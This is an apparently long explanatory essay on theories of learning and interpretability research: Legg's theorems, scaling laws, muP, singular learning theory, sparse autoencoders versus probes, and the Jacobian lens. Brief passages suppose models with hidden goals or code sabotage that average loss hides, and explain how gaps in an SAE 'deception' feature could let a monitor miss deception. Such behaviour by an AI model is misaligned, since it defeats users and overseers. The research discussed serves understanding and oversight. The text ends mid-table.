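The computing analogy is weaker than it looks, because knowing that a machine is Turing-complete reveals almost nothing about what its program does. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that change colour according to their neighbours' colours, is Turing-complete, and so in effect were the personal computers of the 1980s. Probability theory is a better comparison, though it doesn't specify which beliefs to start from or how to finish the calculations in time. Even if Ruthenis is right that all general minds share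 an ability, they need not share a mechanism. He thinks his argument helps to explain the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, but says he does not speak for them.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, is the simplest obstacle to a universal theory of learning. If every possible world is equally likely, no method of prediction does better on average than any other. For example, suppose the possible worlds are the eight strings of three binary digits. Someone who has seen 00 knows only that the string is 000 or 001, so a guess of either 0 or 1 for the third digit has an even chance of being right. The same holds after 01, 10 and 11, so every rule for guessing the third digit is right half the time on average.

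A learner can do better than a coin flip only if it favours some worlds over others and the actual world is among those it favours. Solomonoff's method favours worlds that short programs can generate. Any general theory of intelligence therefore has to include an assumption about what the world is like, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a theory.

Some critics reject that assumption. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by how well an agent performs across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments, but objects to using Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to set the weights.

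People who accept the razor still have to choose the computer on which to measure a program's length. Legg notes that switching from one universal computer to another changes any sequence's measured complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters with endless data, but it can matter a great deal with little data, because a difference of 20 bits changes a program's weight by a factor of about a million.

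### What Legg's theorem rules out

Legg wanted to know whether a theory could be as elegant as Solomonoff's and still run on a computer. He defined the complexity of a sequence, *K*, as the length of the shortest program that generates it, and measured predictors in the same way. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. Legg generously allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and proved the following:

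If a predictor *p* learns every sequence of complexity *n* or less, then *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or *p*. The proof uses the contrary sequence again. A program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, which never learns it. If a predictor learns everything up to 1,000 bits, its contrary sequence must have more than 1,000 bits, and the predictor must be about that complex too. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough for the job, so the bound is nearly exact.

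A second theorem in the paper shows that any consistent formal system of mathematics has a level of complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, beyond which nobody can use it to prove that a given predictor is this powerful. If such a proof existed, a short program could find it by searching through all possible proofs, then print the predictor. The program would then be a short description of a predictor that cannot have one. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

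The first theorem concerns predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, so it doesn't prove that AI must become harder to interpret as it gets better, though commenters on LessWrong have cited it as proof of that. A single complex sequence can be very easy to learn. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random symbols and then contains nothing but 0s.

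The sequences that require a complex predictor are also strange. Legg proved that one short predictor learns every sequence whose first *n* symbols take fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute for all large enough *n*. Any sequence that a real computer generates at a steady pace meets this condition.

But that short predictor is far too slow to use. After 50 symbols, it would run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, a total of about 5 × 10^30 steps, to make one guess. Reversing a guess takes almost no computation, so even for a fast predictor there is a sequence, almost as fast to compute, that it always gets wrong. Legg's proofs do not rule out a short, fast learner that does well in the kind of world people live in.

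### The bitter lesson and the special cases

The history of AI gives a more practical reason to doubt that minds are simple. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds that, over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit growing computing power, above all search and learning, kept beating systems built on researchers' own knowledge. In 1997 a computer using massive search beat Kasparov at chess, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

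Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, also concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and to build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover this complexity.

Sutton claims that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, complains that "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100, so the claim offers little guidance on what to try next. Sutton's examples also concern what works best for building AI, which isn't quite the question here. Researchers who fail to design a good Go player by hand might still be able to explain one that a computer has found. And the winning methods did have built-in structure. Sutton himself says that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same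 small filter at every point of an image.

People who agree about general methods can still disagree about which one to use. According to Trask's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Sutton has since argued that language models are on the wrong path because they learn by imitating people, which babies don't do. Trask replies that imitation saves an enormous amount of computation.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who saw early how much AI would gain from larger networks, goes further than Sutton. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in August 2024, Branwen says "there is no general master algorithm", only very many special cases that a brain or network learns. On this view, intelligence is a search through possible programs, and a more intelligent system differs only in having the computing power to search for longer. Patel objected that his smart friends seem to have more general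 horsepower. Branwen later compared this to graphics chips, where a new chip can train a much smarter network than an old one because it multiplies faster, not because it contains a secret algorithm.

Branwen's evidence is that nobody has found an "IQ gland", a spot in the brain where an injury removes only fluid intelligence. He also notes that people can typically extract from a large network a small one that does a single task equally well. Neither point is decisive, because one procedure could be spread over the whole brain, and a small network might do the task differently from the large one. More importantly, "search through possible programs" is itself a compact general principle, and very close to Solomonoff's. If Branwen is right, there is a general theory of intelligence, but it reveals little about what any particular mind has learned.

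### A short rule with complicated contents

A system's learning rule is the procedure by which experience changes it, and its learned contents are what it learns as a result. Solomonoff and Hutter wrote theories of the rule, whereas Branwen's special cases and Sutton's irredeemable complexity belong to the contents. Much of the dispute disappears once we distinguish the two, because a short rule can produce very complicated contents.

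Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asks in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025) whether programmers would write "tires are usually black" directly into the source code of a general AI. If they did, they would also have to add exceptions for tyres that aren't black and for mud that hides the colour, and so on for everything else in the world, until the code was too long for anyone to follow. The alternative is for the AI to learn these facts, but then the complexity would end up in what it had learned.

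Today's networks fit this description. The basic step of gradient descent is one line of arithmetic, and it produces billions of weights that nobody can read. Anyone with the training code, the starting weights and the training data could in principle reproduce the network. In Legg's sense, the network is hardly more complex than those three things together, and most of that complexity comes from the data. The code, starting weights and data are a short, correct description of the network, but they don't explain how it works.

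The distinction also clarifies Legg's theorem. His predictors can consult the whole sequence so far, and nothing they learn from it counts towards their length, so the theorem limits how simple the rule can be before any learning takes place. What counts as part of the rule therefore depends on the starting point. At the start of training, a language model's rule is the short training code. In a conversation with a user, the model's weights no longer change, so they are all part of the rule, which is now enormous.

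A theory of the rule can therefore be complete and still leave the most important questions about a mind unanswered. Hutter imagined a robot with AIXI for a brain, which would start with almost no knowledge and need a teacher. He asked whether it would threaten the teacher to get more reward, tamper with its own reward system, or turn out friendly. Twelve years after first publishing the rule, he had tentative answers to some of these questions, but he wrote that many were essentially unexplored, and he could not say whether the agent would be safe. He hoped mathematics could settle the questions, since AIXI has an exact definition.

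Biology has a general theory, natural selection, that can be explained in a paragraph, but someone who knew only that paragraph could not work out how the liver breaks down alcohol. The theory is still useful because it applies to every species, including undiscovered ones. A good theory of learning might likewise apply to AI systems that nobody has built, and theories of neural network training aim to predict what a network will learn. But to find out whether a particular model is lying, a researcher would have to examine what it has learned.

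Ruthenis doubts that the contents have to be a mess. In a later plan, *Research Agenda*, he argues that a person's model of the world is already interpretable, because the mind that contains it can read it. This is true of many beliefs, but most people recognise a friend's face instantly and cannot say how. A mind may also be able to read its own contents only because it has learned to use them, in which case an outsider would need another way to read them, such as through concepts that both minds share.

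## Can the training process be understood instead?

Some academics conclude that researchers should explain how training forms a network before trying to explain what any particular network contains, because learning rules are much simpler than what networks learn. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) made an early case for this. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what every line does. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how it tells a cat from a dog.

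### What fits on a page

Lillicrap and Kording thought that understanding a system requires a compact description of it, and they used two games to show why a trained network might not have one. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go seems to need an enormous number of rules, and the ones a player hasn't yet learned still matter, however many they already know. Much everyday knowledge is like this too, such as the fact that clowns often hold balloons. A network has to store such facts, like Byrnes's example of black tyres, in its weights, which makes the weights hard to summarise.

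A page can hold the architecture (how the layers are arranged), the objective (the error formula that training reduces) and the learning rule. Lillicrap and Kording suspected the same is true of brains. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, and most of its genes probably don't code for anything in the brain, so the rules that set up a brain may be much simpler than the adult brain. They wanted neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

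This recipe leaves out the training data, which are far from compact. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of networks that process images, raises the question of whether an explanation of vision would have to include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. The review also suggests that shorter descriptions of trained networks may exist, because only certain sets of weights work well and those sets may have something in common. Lillicrap and Kording allowed for this possibility when they imagined an intermediate language in which programmers could write a strong Go player without training, though nobody had such a language.

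### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues (2026) have since set a more ambitious goal. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they expect a mathematical theory, called learning mechanics, that predicts how training will go and some of the finished network's properties. In this theory, gradients push the weights through the space of possible settings, much as forces push objects through physical space.

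Programmers wrote the equations that govern training, and white-box access lets them record every step. Simon and colleagues conclude that the central obstacle is "not opacity, but complexity". Billions of weights influence one another at every step, and nobody has a simple description of the data. Simon and colleagues nevertheless offer five lines of evidence that simple regularities exist.

Some simplified networks can be solved exactly. The smallest interesting one has two layers with a single weight each, *a* and *b*, and multiplies its input by *u* = *ab*. Suppose the right multiplier is *s*, the error is half the squared difference between *u* and *s*, and both weights start at the same small positive value. With very small training steps, *u* then changes over time *t* at the rate

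$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

so it grows slowly, speeds up, and levels off at *s*. From the same small start, a strong pattern with *s* = 3 grows about three times as fast as a weak one with *s* = 1. Larger networks of this type also learn strong patterns before weak ones, and ordinary networks often pick up simple patterns first.

Theorists also study networks of infinite width, meaning infinitely many activations in each layer. Physicists similarly treat a gas as having infinitely many particles, which gives a law that works well for real gases. Very wide networks train in one of two ways, depending on how the designer scales their weights. In "lazy" training, the output changes, but the internal representations stay close to their random starting values. In "rich" training, the network develops new features.

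The third line of evidence is a set of simple laws that researchers found by measurement. One concerns the curvature of the loss, which is the error that training reduces. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *c*, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − *ηc*, where *η* is the step size. If *η* is 0.1 and *c* is 25, the factor is −1.5, so every step overshoots the bottom and ends further from it. Training is stable only if *c* is below 2/*η*, which is 20 here. When researchers trained real networks using all the data at every step, the sharpest curvature typically rose to about 2/*η* and then stayed near that value. Theorists can largely explain why it stops rising, but not why it rises.

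The remaining evidence comes from rules for choosing training settings and from behaviour that very different networks share, including a tendency to form similar internal representations.

### Scaling laws

Developers measure a language model's loss on text it hasn't seen before. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. It might be expected to depend on hundreds of design choices, but within one family of architectures it follows a power law in the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation. For data, the simplest version is

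$$L(D) = C \times D^{-\alpha}$$

where *L* is the average loss, *D* is the amount of data, and *C* and *α* are constants that researchers find by fitting the curve to measurements.

If *α* is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times as much data multiplies the loss by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, so a loss of 3.0 falls to about 2.4. Halving the loss would take 2^10 = 1,024 times as much data, or only 32 times as much if *α* were 0.2. Developers can therefore train several small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

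The law is still mostly a description. Simon and colleagues compare such laws to Kepler's, which described the planets' orbits long before Newton explained them. Theorists have proposed several causes for the power law, including the geometry of the data, a power law in the tasks themselves, and the way networks pack many features into few neurons. The architecture and the training method may also matter. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from first principles in realistic settings, and Simon and colleagues list making such predictions among their ten open problems.

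Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, claim the first success with language models. They measure, from the text alone, how quickly the statistical link between two words fades with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as more of the preceding text is available. A formula converts these measurements into the scaling law's exponent. The prediction closely matched the results of training two kinds of language model on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. The match is impressive because the formula has no adjustable numbers that could be tuned to fit the results. However, the theory covers only the case where data are the limiting factor, and it was tested on only two collections of text.

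Other attempts explain less. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the power law from the statistics of word use but leaves the exponents' values to a fuller theory. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) obtains exact laws for a toy model that predicts each word only from the previous one. Its curves fit real text closely, but Enoch and Dohmatob describe first-principles explanations as limited "even in simple settings".

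### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Before training, developers choose the learning rate, the step size *η* in gradient descent. If it is too small, training takes too long, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable. Developers usually find a good value by trying many, which would be too expensive for the largest models. A value that works for a small model is normally too large for a wide one.

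Suppose a layer receives 256 activations. Every training step changes the weight on each of them, and because the changes are all meant to reduce the same error, their effects on the next activation tend to add up. A layer that receives 4,096 activations has 16 times as many changes, so a step of the same size moves the next activation about 16 times as far.

The maximal update parameterisation, or muP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced, corrects for this. The version common for language models divides the learning rate of the hidden layers, those between input and output, in proportion to their width. If 0.008 works best at a width of 256, the hidden layers of a model 16 times as wide get 0.008 ÷ 16 = 0.0005. The random starting weights partly cancel out, so their total effect grows only with the square root of the width, and muP makes them 4 times smaller instead of 16. In experiments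 with language models, the best base learning rate, before the division, stayed nearly constant under muP as the models got wider, whereas the best rate under the standard method fell.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best base learning rate settles at a fixed value above zero as width grows. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than language models. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that longer training runs need smaller learning rates even under muP, and adds a separate rule for run length.

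A more serious challenge concerns the explanation itself. In *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) tested muP's assumptions in large experiments. They found that in practical settings, such as training language models, the assumptions hold only briefly at the start. For the rest of the run, wide and narrow models behave similarly mainly because of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. They could largely replace muP with a different schedule for raising the learning rate early in training.

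muP is one of the best examples of theory guiding practice, and developers can use it without knowing anything about what a model has learned. If Kosson and colleagues are right, though, the theory led engineers to a recipe that works for reasons other than the ones it gave. Someone relying on a theory to keep an AI safe would need the reasons to be right too, since a recipe may stop working when conditions change.

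### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed singular learning theory, which starts from the fact that many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, the two-weight network above multiplies its input by 6 whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. Simon and colleagues think the theory's supporters share their goal but use different tools. Much of learning mechanics follows how the weights move during training, while singular learning theory focuses on the shape of the landscape around where they end up.

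Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, *λ*, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. If loss is height, the trained weights lie at the bottom of a valley. As *ε* shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of the bottom shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε*^*λ*.

Suppose a model has two weights, which differ from their trained values by *u* and *v*. If the loss rises by *u*² + *v*², the good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to *ε*, so *λ* = 1. If it rises by (*u* + *v*)², raising one weight can offset lowering the other. The good settings then form a long strip whose area is proportional to √*ε*, so *λ* = ½. When *ε* shrinks by a factor of 100, the disc loses 99% of its area and the strip only 90%. A lower coefficient means that the weights can change more without raising the loss much, and such a solution counts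 as simpler in the theory.

This matters because two networks can do equally well in training and still behave differently afterwards. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower coefficient. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so researchers have to check whether it favours the same solution.

Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, a research organisation that applies the theory to AI safety, told the podcast Manifold that nobody has a scientific understanding of how training puts goals into AI systems. He compared AI to the steam engine, which tinkerers built before anyone had a theory of heat. He hopes mathematicians will prove that some training procedure, such as making two AIs debate each other, ends in honest answers if it runs to completion. Learning theory would then estimate how far short of that point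 a real training run had stopped, which would require a much better theory than anyone has now.

Even measuring the coefficient is hard. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that calculating its exact value generally requires mathematics specific to each model. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and averaging how much the loss rises. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses related measurements on a small language model with 14 million weights to sort words in context into groups that people could recognise, such as sentence openings and pieces of code.

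In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) were the first to compare such estimates with an independently identified mechanism in a pretrained language model. They tested how Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, closes nested brackets. They removed each of its 144 components in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then ranked the components by this change and by estimated coefficient. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

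Ji and colleagues also followed the components through 154 stages of training. Changes in a simpler measure, which reflects how steeply the loss rises around the weights, correlated with changes in a component's importance, typically at 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high, 0.50, when they replaced each component's own importance with the median for the whole model, so the measure mostly reflected a trend that all the components shared. Two other measures were more informative about individual components. They also found that the standard sampling method moved the weights so far that the model's predictions changed, which casts some doubt on earlier estimates for models of this size.

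### Objections to a theory of training

Researchers have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that today's networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the search. Major sciences also usually took decades to develop. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks past failures prove a theory impossible. But Simon and colleagues expect answers to their open problems over the next decade, which is less comforting to someone who expects dangerous AI soon.

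They largely accept that large language models are currently too complicated for a complete theory. In the near term they hope for "local theories" of particular pieces, and they cite scaling laws, muP and better training algorithms as examples that already help. These examples mainly make training cheaper or more predictable, so they are weak evidence that theory will soon make AI safer.

Some critics say that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues want both, but a theory of data is still far off. In a LessWrong discussion of their paper, under *Quick Paper Review*, one commenter observed that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but that nobody has a principled way to work this out from the loss functions for the three tasks.

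AI might also understand itself before people do, which would make the effort pointless. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably work alongside AI for some time, and that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can read. The reviewer in *Quick Paper Review* doubted how useful present theory is and, largely for that reason, found this their weakest reply. Oversight is a good reason to want a readable theory, but it doesn't make one more likely to be ready in time.

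### What an average leaves out

The most important objection for understanding minds is that a theory of weights and losses is too low-level to capture how a model behaves. Simon and colleagues reply that people can study networks at the level of physics, biology or psychology, and that all three will probably be necessary. They see learning mechanics as the physics, mechanistic interpretability as the biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals as the psychology. They concede that their theory alone would be too low-level to answer important questions about meaning.

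Average loss can hide the behaviour that people worry about. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 on a test of a million words. If it writes something unexpected in ten places, and each adds 10 to the total loss, the average rises by only 0.0001. The model could be sabotaging its user's code in those ten places, and its loss would still fit the scaling curve.

Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature because it makes no difference which atoms are moving fast. Lillicrap and Kording argued that brains are different, because each cell may be unique and carry traces of everything that has happened since birth. A trained network has the same problem, since swapping two randomly chosen weights can change what it does.

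A theory of training could also describe averages over many networks. Suppose it predicted that one recipe gives 1 model in 50 a hidden goal and another gives 1 in 5,000. Developers would have a good reason to choose the second recipe, even if they couldn't interpret any of the model's weights. They would still have to examine their model to learn whether it had a hidden goal. They could skip this step only if they had a proof that the recipe never produces such goals, and no existing theory of training comes close to providing one.

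Learning mechanics might make it easier to look inside networks. People who do this often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that a circuit occupies only a few components, and that most features are inactive on most inputs. Simon and colleagues hope to work out from the training process when these assumptions hold. They also list the formal definition of a feature as an open problem.

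## Do trained networks divide into parts people can name?

Explaining a particular network starts with deciding what its parts are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for taking apart an engine, a program or a network: breaking it into simpler parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. Nobody chose a network's parts the way designers chose an engine's, and the units that are easiest to see are a poor guide to what those parts are.

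Those units are the neurons. A neuron is one position in a layer, and it produces one activation at a time. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in 2015 and 2016 went through the neurons of early language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Most neurons don't have such clear roles. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so an accurate name for it would have to list them all. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and neuroscientists have found it in brains too.

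### Directions instead of neurons

Most researchers now look for patterns across many neurons. They call the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, a layer's activations are roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \cdots + f_n d_n$$

Here *x* is the layer's list of activations, each *d* is a direction (a list of the same length), and each *f* is the strength of one feature. In a layer with 4,000 neurons, the feature "this text is French" might be a pattern across all 4,000.

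If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a layer could hold no more features than it has neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than that by using directions that are only roughly perpendicular, which causes some interference between features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks that learned to do this.

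For example, suppose two neurons have to represent three features, French, code and chess. The features' directions are as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees to each other, so French is (1, 0), code is (−0.5, 0.87) and chess is (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

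| Features present | Activations | French reads | Code reads | Chess reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that appears alone comes through perfectly. Two together each come through at half strength, and all three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rare. If each feature independently appears in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in about 3 texts out of 10,000. If each independently appears in half of all texts, this happens in half of all texts. The example also shows why neurons are hard to name, since the first neuron's activation changes with all three features.

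The hypothesis probably doesn't hold for everything a network represents. Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires two directions that have no meaning individually.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers can see the activations but don't know the features' directions, their strengths, or even how many features there are. However, only a few features should be present at a time, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that uses this clue. The approach comes from older work on sparse coding, some of it by neuroscientists studying vision.

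First, researchers run a great deal of text through the model and record the activations *x* at one layer. The SAE's first half, the encoder, turns each *x* into a much longer list of strengths:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e)$$

*W*ₑ and *b*ₑ are weights that the SAE learns, and the maximum sets every negative strength to zero. This long list, mostly zeros, is the sparse code. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by its feature's direction and adds everything up to give a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce the loss

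$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the reconstruction, so it penalises features that leave something out. The second is the total strength of the features, multiplied by a weight *λ* that the researchers set. The directions must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the second term by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

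Without the second term, the encoding would be useless. In the example above, the activations (1, 0) can be reconstructed perfectly as French at strength 1, or as French at 1.5 plus code and chess at 0.5 each, because code and chess together cancel part of French. The second term is *λ* for the first reconstruction and 2.5*λ* for the second, so training favours the first.

The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. If *λ* is 0.1 and the true strength of French is 1, a strength of 1 gives a total loss of 0.1, whereas 0.95 gives 0.0025 for the error plus 0.095 for the penalty, or 0.0975. Training therefore settles on the lower value. Later designs avoid this, for instance by keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths without penalizing them.

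Features get their names in a separate step. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages where a feature is strongest and suggests what they have in common.

### The features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known success came in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The largest SAE had room for about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were typically active at once. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When the researchers held this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. They also found features related to bugs in code, flattery and deception.

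This was good evidence that a large model contains some directions people can name, and that changing them changes the model's behavior as their names suggest. It was much weaker evidence of a complete list. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them, and roughly two-thirds of its 34 million slots never became active in the team's tests.

### Problems with the dictionary

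Researchers often call the set of features a dictionary, and if a network really had one, training an SAE twice should produce the same dictionary both times. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 by repeating the training on the same data with different random starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only about 30% of the features recurred. The figure depends on the SAE's design, and an older type was more consistent. The low overlap could also arise if the layer has millions of real features and each dictionary, being too small to hold them all, contains a different but equally correct selection. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

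The features found also depend on the SAE's size. In the Claude study, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. It doesn't make any of the features wrong, but somebody has to choose how finely to divide the network, and nobody knows whether one scale fits it best.

Feature absorption is a worse problem for anyone who wants to rely on the names. Chanin and colleagues (2024) found SAE features that seemed to mean "this word starts with S" but did not activate on particular words, such as "short". This follows from the sparsity penalty in the loss function. Suppose the activations for "short" combine two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the word itself. Using a separate feature for each direction adds 2*λ* to the penalty. A single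 feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activations at strength 1.41 and adds only 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favors an SAE whose "short" feature includes the initial S and whose general S feature does not activate on that word. If a "deception" feature had similar gaps, a monitor that relied on it would miss whichever forms of deception were common enough to have their own features.

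Finally, SAEs leave out a good deal of information. The reconstructions in the Claude study accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so as much as 35% was missing. Also in 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and ran the model on the reconstructions in place of its real activations. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, which shows that it had been using some of the information the SAE dropped.

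### The contest with probes

A linear probe is a simpler tool that starts with a concept people have already named. Researchers collect prompts that people have labelled, for example as harmful or harmless, and train a direction *w* and a number *b* so that *w* · *x* + *b* is positive for one group and negative for the other. This takes little computing, but it finds only concepts someone thought to look for, whereas SAEs were attractive because they might reveal others.

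In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts of a different kind from the training examples. If an SAE had isolated the model's own concept of harmful intent, a detector built on a few of its features should have worked well on the unfamiliar prompts too. It did worse than a linear probe, a method that Smith and colleagues said needed little compute and was "really good". The result contributed to the team's decision to deprioritise SAE research.

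Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested probes under difficult conditions, such as having few labelled examples. Averaged over their datasets, probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary ones in every condition. SAEs had at first looked promising for spotting poor data and misleading correlations, but simple methods worked equally well. Some earlier work had reported successes for SAEs, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* points out that three of the best examples each studied one case in detail and that their comparisons with simpler methods varied in rigour. Newer SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* the researchers warn that reconstruction accuracy may be a poor guide to whether an SAE is useful.

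These contests are less decisive than they look. In a discussion of the DeepMind post, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly and completely into human concepts might not produce better detectors than a probe. He thought the experiments tested a separate question, whether a detector generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, and that the team had also changed strategy because of other failed applications and defects such as absorption.

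Another commenter in the same thread thought the contest was unfair because it began with a human concept. The model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that agrees with the human one 98% of the time. A probe trained on human labels would find the human concept, but predicting the model's behaviour would require the model's own. The commenter suggested testing instead whether SAEs help predict that behaviour, such as when the model will refuse a request.

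Researchers have good reason to expect such mismatches. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognised elephants by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a technique from the mathematics of waves, and researchers understood its method only afterwards. People can name all these parts, but a probe for "fish" would not have shown that the model relied on fingers.

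Marks also described a task where SAEs seemed to offer something probes could not. A system had learned to guess people's professions from short biographies, partly by relying on their gender. Researchers used SAE features to find and remove the gender-related parts of the system, without any data that separated gender from profession. A later check showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which made the result less impressive. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but still expected harder cases in which nobody could collect data to separate the wanted concept from the unwanted one.

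### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported a different way of finding nameable parts, one that starts from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the direction that makes a model more likely to say each word, either immediately or later on. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes at one layer affect the last layer:

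$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

*h*ₗ is the list of activations at layer *ℓ*, and *h*(final) is the list at the last layer, for the same position in the text or any later one. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes whatever is peculiar to one context. Multiplying *J*ₗ by the model's output weights for a word gives that word's direction at layer *ℓ*. A "word" here is strictly a token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads and writes.

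The lens can show concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activations alone, the answer became 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

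Any direction that encodes "spider" might have worked equally well, so Gurnee and colleagues also derived a pattern for each concept independently, by averaging the model's activations on texts about it. They then split each pattern into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder, and swapped the two parts separately.

| Test | Swap with lens directions | Swap with the lens part of the pattern | Swap with the remainder |
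|---|---|---|---|
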